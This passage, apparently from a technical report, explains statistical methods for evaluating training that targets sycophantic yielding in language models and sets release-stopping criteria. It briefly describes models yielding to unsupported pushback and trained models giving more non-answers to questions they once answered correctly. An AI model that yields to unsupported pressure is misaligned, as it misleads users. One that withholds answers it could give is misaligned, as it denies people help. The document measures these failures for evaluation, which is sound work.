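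Testing both versions of a model on the same questions gives more precise comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends calculating the difference d on each question and using

standard error = √(variance of d / n).

Suppose training corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and spoils 40, raising accuracy from 80% to 82%. The paired 95% confidence interval for this gain is plus or minus 2 points, whereas treating the two sets of answers as independent would give plus or minus 3.4 points. To measure warranted updating, developers should compare the model before and after training on questions that both versions got wrong, because the errors that remain after training may be unusually hard to correct.

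Different framings of one question don't count as independent questions. With m framings for each of n questions, the effective sample size is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. If ρ is 0.5, then 100 questions with ten framings each are worth about 182 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions to calculate its error bars. It cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

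The choice of what to resample also limits the conclusion. De Marez and colleagues had 28,704 paired observations but only 87 distinct questions. The benefit of instruction tuning was clear when they resampled questions, but not when they resampled the 23 pairs of models. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about the models they tested than about instruction tuning in general.

The simple formula is unreliable for small samples, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues. If a model never yields in 50 conversations, the formula gives an interval of zero width. Yet a model that yields 5.8% of the time would produce that result in one test out of 20.

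### Results that should stop a release

Developers should set limits before seeing the results, so that they can't adjust the limits to suit the model. A large fall in warranted updating is the strongest reason not to release a model, because users could no longer reliably correct its mistakes by showing it evidence. Model B would fail because its rate of warranted updating fell from 70% to 10%.

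The confidence interval matters as well as the average. Suppose the developers will accept a fall in updating of up to 5 points, and they measure a 2-point fall with an interval from a 7-point fall to a 3-point rise. The true fall could still exceed the limit, so they should wait until they have tested more questions. A medical model might need a stricter limit than a general chatbot.

A large rise in non-answers to questions the original model answered correctly, or a clear fall in clean accuracy, should also stop a release. Model C fails on both. High invariance shouldn't compensate for any of these failures. If unsupported yielding hasn't fallen on new types of framing, the training hasn't achieved its purpose, and there is little reason to accept its side effects.

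Persistent errors are harder to judge because the original model made them too. They should stop a release if the trained model makes them with more confidence, or if it now answers incorrectly under many framings where the original answered correctly.
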